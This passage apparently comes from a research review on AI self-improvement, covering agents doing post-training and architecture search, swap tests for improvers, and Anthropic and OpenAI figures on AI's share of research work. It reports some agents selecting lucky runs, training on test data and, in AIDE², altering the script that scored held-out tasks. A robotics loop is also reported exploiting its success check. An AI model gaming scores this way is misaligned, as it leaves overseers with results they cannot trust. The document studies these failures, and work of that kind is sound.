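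The true rate of change may be somewhat higher, since Lim and colleagues could identify the source of the training data in fewer than half of the relevant experiments. They also call agents reliable at carrying out a plan, which seems generous because they could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs.

In a controlled test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an experiment log, a library of practical advice and a second agent that reviewed its checkpoints. With this support, it closed 75.1 per cent of the gap to the official model on three benchmarks, up from 48.6 per cent without it. The main agent followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving its plan but none of the 21 for changing it. On HumanEval, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote the reinforcement learning code but never ran it, and instead launched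 14 rounds of fine-tuning on examples.

Lim and colleagues then restarted three finished runs from the middle and told the agent to switch to reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the model reached 65.2 per cent, compared with 47.8 when the agent followed its own plan. On HumanEval it reached 62.8 instead of 52.0, and on the competition maths test it solved two of 30 problems instead of none. When the researchers only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its plan in all three cases and did no better. They had chosen the new method and when to switch after seeing how each run ended, so the experiment shows that a better approach existed, but not that a supervisor would usually find it in time.

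These controlled tests used a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Lim and colleagues also tried the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but found them less reliable for these tests, because their scores varied widely or they trained on test data. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models also stick to their first plan.

A November preprint, *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), offers another explanation for stalled progress. Most systems guide the agent with one overall score, which may show that something is wrong but not what to fix. When gains stall, Sage-Evolve breaks the score down by type of failure. If that doesn't help, it adds harder questions and then related tasks.

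In one case, the breakdown showed that 31 per cent of the model's answers were too long and got cut off. The agent traced this to the training data, where the newer examples lacked the written-out reasoning that the older ones contained. It rewrote the newer examples to include reasoning, and the share of answers cut off fell to 8 per cent. The model's score on a test of reading long texts rose from 87.2 to 90.3.

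Across eight benchmarks, the method averaged 73.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for a version guided by the overall score alone. Each benchmark had a separately trained model, so no single model had all these gains. On PostTrainBench, the Sage-Evolve harness raised the average for agents running Opus 4.8 from 35.7 to 42.3 per cent. These figures are unweighted averages of the seven benchmarks, on which the official versions score about 60.

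Better information alone isn't enough, because the agents that Lim and colleagues tested had a reviewer's advice and ignored the most important part. In Sage-Evolve, a fixed rule makes the agent look at the problem differently once progress falls below a threshold. The Amazon system had a similar rule, which called for a new category of experiment if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. In both systems, people had decided in advance when the agents should move on. Sage-Evolve also fine-tunes on examples throughout, so its agent never has to make the switch to reinforcement learning that Lim and colleagues' agents avoided.

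### From post-training to a new base model

Pretraining also involves preparing data, running long jobs, finding faults and telling real gains from luck. Agents that can do this in post-training could plausibly help run a pretraining process that people had already built. These experiments don't show whether agents could design a better process. All the agents began with a model that someone else had pretrained, and much of their early progress came from drawing out abilities the model already had. None of them had to design a new architecture or decide what a base model should learn.

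The models that the agents trained did not become better agents either. Opus 4.5 improved a small Gemma model, but that model was not then used to improve anything else. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to train models to do post-training themselves. It generates large numbers of post-training tasks, and the records of agents working on them can serve as training data.

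Mistakes in pretraining would also waste more time and money. Shi and colleagues note that researchers can repeat runs of very small models to average out chance, but at 30 billion parameters each repeat is expensive. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a full-size pretraining run, so they have to catch problems early. An agent that sticks to its first plan wastes at most ten hours on PostTrainBench, but it could waste months in pretraining.

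## Can AI agents improve the architecture and pretraining of base models?

Researchers automated the design of neural networks well before language-model agents existed. In neural architecture search, a program builds candidate networks, trains each one briefly and uses their scores to choose what to try next. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern form in 2017 by training one network to propose others. Its designs rivalled those of human experts, but the search took a huge amount of computing power, as Jeong, Kim and Kim recount in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026). Later methods needed much less computing power. Some trained a single oversized network and tested parts of it as candidates.

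In nearly all of these searches, the program picked from a menu of options that people had written. The menu might offer three filter sizes for each layer, or the option of skipping it. The program could find a combination nobody had thought of, but it couldn't add options to the menu, and people usually had to write a new one for a new kind of task.

A language-model agent edits the program that defines and trains the network. It can write a component that isn't on a predefined list, change the optimiser in the same edit, or speed up slow code without changing what the network computes. But it searches less systematically. Jeong and colleagues describe each of a language model's proposals as close to an independent sample, which makes this kind of search a poor way to find out how several design choices work together.

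### Which gains are cheap to check

The easiest improvement to verify is code that runs the same training faster. An engineer can check that the outputs still match and then time a few steps. This works even on a full-size model, because the engineer can measure the speedup without finishing the training run.

A better optimiser, learning-rate schedule or data order changes what the model learns from each step, so measuring the effect requires training models. Two runs of the same recipe differ slightly by chance, so it takes many repeats to detect a gain of half a per cent.

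New architectures also need those repeats, and often new settings. The learning rate that suits the old network may be wrong for the new one, which would make a good design look bad. The design also has to keep its advantage at full size. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model may only become clear after millions of dollars of training.

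### Faster training code

The best-known gain at full size came from AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores them. The system keeps high-scoring versions in a pool and builds later ones from them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini. A chip splits a large multiplication into blocks that fit in its fast memory, and the block sizes affect the speed. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing them. The team used half of a set of matrix shapes from real use to search for the rule and the other half to test it. The routine became 23 per cent faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

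Making the routine 23 per cent faster cut total training time by only 1 per cent because the routine was a small part of training. Running 23 per cent faster means taking about 19 per cent less time, so the routine must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of training time. Even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve's rule worked in production, which has been shown for few of the results below, and a Gemini model helped to train Gemini. But faster code produces the same model sooner, not a more capable one, so the next round of AlphaEvolve gains only the time saved.

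Anthropic's figures are much larger. The company gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. According to its essay *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Some reports, such as Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, say only that Claude can accelerate training code by about 52 times. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that the test optimises a model on a CPU node, a machine with ordinary processors. Large pretraining runs use thousands of specialised chips, and much of the difficulty is in moving data between them, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster.

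How much an agent can gain also depends on how inefficient the code was at the start. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 chips in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that before about the nineteenth record, each 1 per cent improvement cost around $200 of labour, because contestants were mostly bringing in techniques that others had already developed. After that, the same improvement cost around $2,500.

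An agent that starts from slow code can make the easy improvements first. Anthropic's test still shows progress, since its newer models did far better than older ones on the same kind of task. But the test is much weaker evidence of how much they could improve training code that experts have spent years refining.

### Agents against the NanoGPT record

METR measured that directly by giving the code for record 78, from March 2026, to agents running six different models. The contest allows almost any change that doesn't touch the data or the target, so a record can come from faster code, a better recipe or a new architecture. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) contrasts it with a newer contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and its settings.

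The result is what METR calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, but the person would achieve more with a larger one because the agent runs out of useful ideas sooner.

To estimate what human work costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants. They said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 per cent, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the labour behind each record, and raised those estimates to match the interviews. Its final estimate was 16 hours per percentage point, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

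Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code many times, so the agents had only selected lucky runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent.

Once an agent levels off, its horizon is roughly its total gain in percentage points multiplied by what each point costs in human labour. At $2,500 a point, an agent that stalls at 1.3 per cent has a horizon of $3,250. The horizon is therefore very sensitive to the human cost. If a point really costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon drops to $120, because people overtake the agent before it finds its main improvements. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the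 human effort. Its estimate leaves out about 500 further hours that one contestant spent thinking and talking about ideas.

The speed-up is small, and its size is a firmer result than the horizon. Some of it was also specific to the contest. Opus 4.8's best change was to give the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which shortened the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390. GPT-5.5 studied its timing logs and rewrote the code that loads the data. The contest's maintainer liked both changes. He would have rejected others, such as freezing part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target, because they were fitted too closely to the contest's target. In his view, about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's should go into the shared code. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

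METR's agents probably wasted money, because running experiments usually made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. A cheaper set-up would have reached the same improvements sooner, but METR doubts that it would have found many more. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out too late for the test.

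### Five-minute experiments

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very simple version of this kind of search, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent edits a single file that contains the model's architecture, optimiser and training loop. The program then trains a small model for five minutes on one chip and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it if not, then tries another. It can finish about a hundred experiments overnight.

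Karpathy reported that about 700 edits over two days produced some 20 improvements to a 12-layer model. He then applied them to a 24-layer model, which was still tiny by commercial standards. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a larger gain than METR's agents achieved, but those agents started from code that had already been improved over 78 successive records. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* calls autoresearch a working demonstration. It shows that the loop runs, but not how far such research scales.

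The five-minute limit makes experiments easy to compare, but it favours changes that help early in training. A learning rate that speeds up early progress may do worse than a lower one after a month of training.

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, claim to have improved on Karpathy's loop by using reinforcement learning to train the agent as it works. They measure results in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. After a night on one H100, the agent had lowered the score from 2.847 to 2.681. Random changes to the settings achieved a third of that gain, reaching 2.791. After a week and more than 2,000 further experiments, the agent had lowered the score only to 2.608.

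There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has never released. They report about 300 experiments for the overnight run in the abstract but 101 in the results. One of their reward formulas has the wrong sign, so an agent trained on it would learn to make the model worse. Their method is plausible, but the paper adds little to the evidence from Karpathy's loop.

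### Searching for new architectures

Jeong and colleagues divided the work between a language model and an older kind of search. Their system, AgentNAS, has three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes architectures, sees how they score after short training runs and proposes more, until it stops making progress.
2. It takes the best design and marks up to 20 places where a component could change, then writes up to eight alternatives for each.
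3. A conventional search program looks for the combination of components that works best.

The language model writes the alternatives, and the search tests combinations of them. With 20 places and eight alternatives for each, there are 8²⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion, and the search tests at most 160. An early trial gave every operation its own alternatives, which produced as many as 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to search effectively.

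AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which included recognising images, labelling sounds and reading heart signals. On one task, with images projected onto a sphere, the language model's best design had an error rate of 45.08 per cent, and the conventional search lowered it to 38.71. Jeong and colleagues found in further tests that the language model improved designs quickly and then stopped making progress, and that switching to the conventional search at that point improved them further. The main results come from one run per task, and every network had to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. None of the 17 tasks involved pretraining a large language model.

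In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for about ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual image-recognition network, in which the attention mechanism compares features of the image instead of locations. They chose this problem partly because the agent couldn't fall back on standard recipes. The agent ran roughly a hundred experiments, one at a time, using about 2,400 chip-hours.

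On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. About 80 per cent of the gain came from the first change the agent kept, which added a feedforward layer to each block. That layer is a standard part of the Transformer, but the starting design lacked it. After the first 13 experiments, the agent mostly tried small variations, and only six of the next 29 experiments helped.

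The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and told it to base its proposals on them. The share of proposals that changed the code itself, rather than only the settings, rose from 5 to 76 per cent. Safdar and Saadeldin think the wider choice of actions influenced the agent's productivity most. But they changed the instructions at the same time as they added the papers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

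On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of images, 18 proposals raised accuracy by a total of 0.26 percentage points, from 77.65 to 77.91. The improved network also had 20 per cent more weights, so its design may be no better at the same size. Towards the end, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another variation on the current one. Lim and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents doing post-training. Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of their agent's repetition on their own procedure, which, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept a change only if it immediately beat the best design so far.

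ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designed new attention mechanisms. The best one raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human improvement, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. These figures measure the size of an improvement, not how long it took, and a better attention mechanism in a test model doesn't improve the system that found it. They therefore don't support the article's conclusion that the system was "nearly three times faster at improving itself". Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always supply the initial purpose and the core ideas.

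None of these searches has produced anything comparable to the Transformer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that efforts such as Karpathy's had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This fits the published results, but progress doesn't always depend on new ideas. METR (2026) attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up in the NanoGPT contest to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, a further 3-fold to ideas they adapted and only 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. An agent that could only find and adapt known ideas would still have been useful there for a long time.

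### When a small gain meets a larger model

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found an improvement that didn't carry over to a larger network. The agent removed drop-path, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising the examples. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 6 million weights, this raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. When the researchers tried the same change on a network of 22 million weights, accuracy fell by 0.60 points.

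This is probably because the small network already struggled to learn the training images, so a technique that made learning harder hurt it, while the larger network could memorise the images and needed something to discourage that. Two other settings that discourage memorisation had also hurt the small network and helped the large one. The task had changed too, from ten image categories to a hundred, so size may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the agent needed to retest its old settings, but it had carried them over without comment and retested them because the researchers told it to.

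A loop that designed base models would have to check routinely whether gains hold as models grow, usually by training several small models of increasing size. Suppose a new design saves 4 per cent of the training compute at 100 million weights, 3 per cent at 400 million and 2 per cent at 1.6 billion. If the saving keeps falling by one point with each fourfold increase in size, it will reach zero at about 26 billion. A team that had tested only the smallest model would have used a full-size training run on a change that saved nothing. Some methods instead help more as models grow, and a search on small models alone would discard them.

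Some ideas from small models do work in large ones. Human researchers invented Muon, an optimiser now in wide use, as an entry in the NanoGPT contest. It was the only idea among the first 20 records that METR counts as an invention. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used it to pretrain Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, but human researchers first had to modify it to keep the training stable.

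### A released model with AI-made parts

In October 2026, the start-up Recursive Superintelligence released Flint, a coding model that can run on a laptop. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026), chief executive Richard Socher told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process that produced Flint. Wired tested the model for several days and found that it handled programming requests smoothly, but that test can't confirm who or what designed it.

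The company's own account is more careful. In Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the builders are a "small team of people and agents" who worked for less than four months. An automated research system, the Eureka Machine, "helped develop" nearly every part, including the data, optimisers and training recipes. Recursive gives three examples in some detail:

- **Architecture.** Flint is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each fragment of text. The system started from a design with 35 billion weights, of which 3 billion were active at a time, and tried different numbers and widths of experts. It arrived at 40 billion weights with 2.5 billion active, which the company projected to be the best balance of speed and coding ability among the options tested.
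- **Compression.** After training, the system found a way to store the weights with less precision. The compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the original on Recursive's benchmarks.
- **Code for running the model.** The system wrote routines that make Flint faster on Apple and Nvidia chips.

Only the first of these concerns the design of a base model, and it resembles traditional architecture search because the system adjusted the dimensions of a known type of network. Compression and faster routines make the finished model cheaper to use. Nobody outside the company can say how much of Flint's quality comes from automated research, because outsiders don't know which decisions people made or how well the same team would have done without the system.

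*Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia backed up one of Recursive's claims, saying that the company's code made Flint 55 per cent faster on an Nvidia machine. This kind of gain is the easiest to check, but Nvidia is also an investor in Recursive. The benchmark scores come from Recursive itself, as Infobae notes.

Four months earlier, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed the best scores to date on standard tests of training a small model within a fixed budget, training one quickly, and writing fast code for chips. Flint goes further because Recursive put the system's work into a model that people can download.

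Each of these results can be part of a loop that rebuilds base models only if the improvement holds at a larger model size, is used in a real base model, and makes that model better at finding the next improvement.

| Result | What the AI changed | Did the gain hold on a larger model? | Is it in a released base model? | Did that model run the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Training code | Yes, at full size | Yes, Gemini | Not shown |
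| Anthropic's training-code task | Training code | Not shown | No | No |
| METR's NanoGPT test | Mostly schedules and settings | Not tested | No | No |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Settings and parts of the architecture | Yes, with twice as many layers | No | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Settings and number of layers | Not tested | No | No |
| Jeong and colleagues | Architecture | Not tested | No | No |
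| Safdar and Saadeldin | Architecture and settings | Some did, some reversed | No | No |
| Flint | Architecture, compression and code | Used in the 40-billion model | Yes, Flint | Not shown |

The last column has no successes partly because, as in the post-training experiments, most of the models being improved are too small to do research themselves. Flint is an exception because it can write code. Recursive says it wants a research process that improves with each model it produces, and calls Flint the starting point. To show that it has such a process, the company would have to use Flint or a successor in the Eureka Machine and find that the machine made better discoveries as a result.

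## Has any system been shown to get better at improving itself?

A few small experiments suggest that a system can get better at improving itself, but none shows a system whose ability to do so keeps growing. Most published results report rising scores, which can't settle the question because scores can rise for many rounds while the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, stays the same.

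Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks. In each round, a script that never changes reads the agent's failures and fixes a fifth of them. The agent solves 52 tasks after the first round, about 62 after the second and about 94 after the tenth. The agent has improved in every round, but the improvement isn't recursive because the script is no better at fixing agents than it was at the start.

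The size of the gains doesn't show whether the improver got better either. Here the gains shrink from 12 tasks to fewer than two because fewer failures remain. If the script had improved after the first round and fixed 24 per cent of the remaining failures in the second, it would still have gained slightly less than in the first. So the shrinking gains of SELFWRITE, the model that repeatedly edited its own weights, don't show whether its later versions were better or worse editors. Gains can also grow while the improver stays the same, if the system reaches a state that is easier to improve.

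### Five claims and a test for the recursive part

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the first one | A comparison on tasks that played no part in choosing any version, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets |
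| Accumulation | Gains build up from round to round | A test of each retained version on the same held-out tasks |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when someone runs it again | At least two independent runs of the whole loop, with held-out results and their spread |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

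The unchanging script could satisfy the first three rows. Only improver gain and compounding concern the ability to improve. A swap test for an improver gain works like this:

1. Keep a copy of an early improver and a copy of a later one.
2. Make two identical copies of one starting system. Equal scores aren't enough, because two systems with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve.
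3. Let each improver work on one copy, with the same budget.
4. Test the two resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has used, with a grader that guided neither of them.
5. Repeat the comparison to see how much the difference varies by chance.

In the example, the scripts from rounds one and ten would each raise a fresh copy of the original agent from 40 tasks to 52, so the improver gain is zero. If the round-ten script had raised it to 55, the gain would be three tasks. To show compounding, researchers would have to run more swap tests and find that these gains were growing.

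Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the early and late improvers never work on the same one.

### What the published studies tested

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. They kept the 114 that ran an improvement loop and reported the results. In 90 of those, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

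Of those 90 studies, 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used for any selection. Others used some of the test tasks to pick the best version, held out only part of the test or didn't explain how they separated test tasks from selection tasks. Only 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. In 37 per cent, the loop was compared with another method on a matched budget, which matters because generating more candidates with the original system can also raise a score.

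Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of them made some related comparison, and in 22 the researchers' own method did better. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Three more used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. The rest tested something else or made no comparison.

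An AI assistant proposed most of the classifications behind these figures, and people checked only some of them. A person independently classified a random sample, and a third reader sided with that person in 174 of the 177 disagreements they settled. Among the sampled studies that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45 per cent had tested on unused tasks and 14 per cent had audited reruns, so the 60 per cent figure is probably too high. The count of four is more reliable because the improver comparisons were coded separately and blind.

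The search also missed papers that describe similar systems in different terms, and it couldn't cover unpublished work at private laboratories, which have the strongest models and the largest computing budgets. When a paper doesn't mention a test, that doesn't mean its system failed it.

### The four studies with a matched swap test

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest of the four tests. The system can create training data, edit a harness or fine-tune weights, and a scheduler decides which to do next. After each "term", a full cycle of improvement on a fixed budget, another layer revises the scheduler. The model being improved is a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, and it is also used for every role in the improvement loop.

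After the first term, the researchers made two copies of the improved system. The original improver raised one copy's average score on four coding, science and maths benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2, which is direct evidence that the revised improver was better at improving the system.

Tan and colleagues then continued both paths to a fifth term and described the result as compounding. But the gain per term fell from 7.2 points to 1.4 on the path with a changing improver, and from 4.9 to 0.7 on the other. The changing improver's advantage shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, although the ratio between the two gains rose from about 1.5 to 2. Neither figure is conclusive, because after the second term the two improvers were working on different systems. Six frontier models that improved their own harnesses also gained less each time, averaging 7.3, 2.8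 and then 1.2 points.

*Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws overview figures for scientific papers. The system follows one set of written instructions to draw and another, the updater, to turn feedback into better drawing instructions. The researchers gave the first updater and a later one the same drawing instructions and feedback. On 48 new papers, the system drew 9.90 percentage points more of the required relationships correctly with the later updater's instructions than with the first's. However, people supplied the feedback, chose between the candidates and decided which updates to keep. This was also a single comparison from one starting point, so it can't show whether the gains were growing.

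In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), one model designs ways to divide a task among several agents, runs them, grades the results and trains on records of the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the trained model was better than the original at improving these designs on the same tasks. But the gains were in scores from AI judges, and one of the two outside judges had also generated the training tasks. On two benchmarks that a program could grade, scores were flat or slightly down, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

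The fourth study, from 2024, presented the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, a program that improves other programs and can work on its own code. Its developers tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks and starting solutions. Self-improvement helped when STOP used GPT-4 but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model. Testing successive versions this way is a suitable method for studying whether improvements compound, but the mixed result is weak evidence that they do.

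So none of the four establishes that self-improvement compounds. They changed instructions, program code, training data or the weights of existing models, and none pretrained a new base model.

A fifth comparison, a swap test in AIDE², found no advantage. An agent that the loop had discovered and one that people had designed each ran the improvement process three times from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

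### How a loop can fool itself

A loop that always keeps the highest score will report progress even if every change is useless. Suppose it tests 99 proposals, each exactly as good as the original, and luck typically moves a score by five points. The loop accepts a proposal only when its score is the highest so far. The chance of that is 1 in 2 for the first proposal, 1 in 3 for the second, and so on down to 1 in 100 for the last. These chances add up to an average of 4.2 accepted "improvements". If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the reported gain averages about 12.5 points, although the average gain on a fresh, unbiased test would be zero.

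Reusing the test makes this worse, because the results of earlier rounds influence which changes the system proposes next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often loops accept changes that don't help, which they call false promotions. A small language model had 200 rounds to improve a program that predicts forest cover type, with up to eight proposals per round. The loops used the same 2,000 examples in every round to choose among proposals, and the researchers used 50,000 others to check which changes had really helped.

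Over 30 runs, the worst method accepted about 429 changes, of which 89, or 20.7 per cent, were false promotions. Increasing the test from 2,000 to 10,000 examples only reduced false promotions from 75 to 71 in a loop that simply kept the best proposal.

Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, made none. It gives the proposing model only the decision to accept or reject a change, so the model can't learn from the scores. It also calculates how likely the new version's lead would be if each example on which the old and new versions disagree were decided by a coin toss. The standard of proof rises as the search goes on, to account for every sequence of decisions that could have led to that point. With an overall risk of 5 per cent and eight proposals per round, each comparison in the first round has an error allowance of about 0.16 per cent. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the allowance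 is below one in a quadrillion.

Despite this strictness, REUSE improved the program's true accuracy by 7.02 points, almost as much as the 7.04 points from the loop that kept the best proposal. False promotions therefore inflated the number of apparent improvements much more than they harmed the final program. A simpler statistical correction also eliminated false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it rejected so many useful changes that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points. Sun and colleagues tested these methods on a single classification task, so the rates could be quite different for coding agents or model training.

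New test tasks don't help if the grader misses the same errors as the system. Suppose the judge that guides a loop scores long answers too highly, and this bias adds ten points to the final system's score. A final-test judge with half that bias will overstate the gain by five points, however many new questions it grades. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

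A system can also exploit the test itself. One robotics loop used an invisible sphere around the target to check whether a robot arm had reached it, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The loop kept accepting new skills, but after 123 rounds the robot had never completed the task. In AIDE², an evolved agent altered a script that scored held-out tasks. An outside check can expose a misleading score, as the public leaderboard did for A-Evolve-Training.

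### A swap test for base models

In a loop that rebuilds base models, the model is a large part of the improver. A swap test would give the old and new models the same training recipe to improve, with the same tools and experimental compute, and compare the resulting models. The developer would have to train two full-size successors to find out which model was the better improver. It could use small models instead, but would have to check that the advantage held for larger ones.

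METR's NanoGPT test compared models that started from the same training code with the same maximum budget. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real speed-ups where the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found none. This is evidence that newer models are better at improving training code. But people also worked on those newer models, so the test can't show how much of the progress came from the older models' help.

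## How much is AI already speeding up the making of new models?

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and the best outside estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. AI is probably the main cause of the speedup. No laboratory has published a swap test of its full-size models, so the evidence is indirect, and much of the strongest evidence is secret. It consists of figures on how much work AI does, employees' accounts of how much it helps, and the test scores of successive models.

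### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's August 2026 Risk Report credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

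The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to who solved the problem. If an engineer spends a day finding out why a training run keeps failing, and Claude then writes the forty-line fix, all forty lines count as Claude's.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is an attempt to measure how much responsibility Claude has for the company's AI research and development. By this index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index will be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project.

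A year earlier, the company had asked 132 of its engineers about their use of Claude. They said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). That figure can't serve as a starting point for the index because it covers only tasks the engineers could hand over completely.

OpenAI uses a different standard. In September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. A person still had to step in during more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

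OpenAI has also reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to running coding models. This reflects how much the company uses AI help, but not how much research that help produces. The rise is also hard to interpret without knowing the starting share, since going from 0.1 to 10 per cent would be a hundredfold increase.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement, a level that none of its earlier public releases had reached. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card that gives this rating and describes the model's tests and risks. The card also covers GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach High. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they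 worked in 2024. The rating describes what a model can do for a researcher, so OpenAI could give it without knowing how much sooner the next model will arrive.

These are all companies' reports on their own products. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes an independent test, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, but they show that agents can do all of a project's engineering without producing research that experts accept.

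### From more code to more research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output has risen. Every economic model he used put the uplift from coding agents alone above two. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa has.

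A common formula from economics shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose that a researcher's output *R* depends on the amount of code *C* and the amount of other work *O*, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results:

*R* = *C*ᵃ × *O*¹⁻ᵃ

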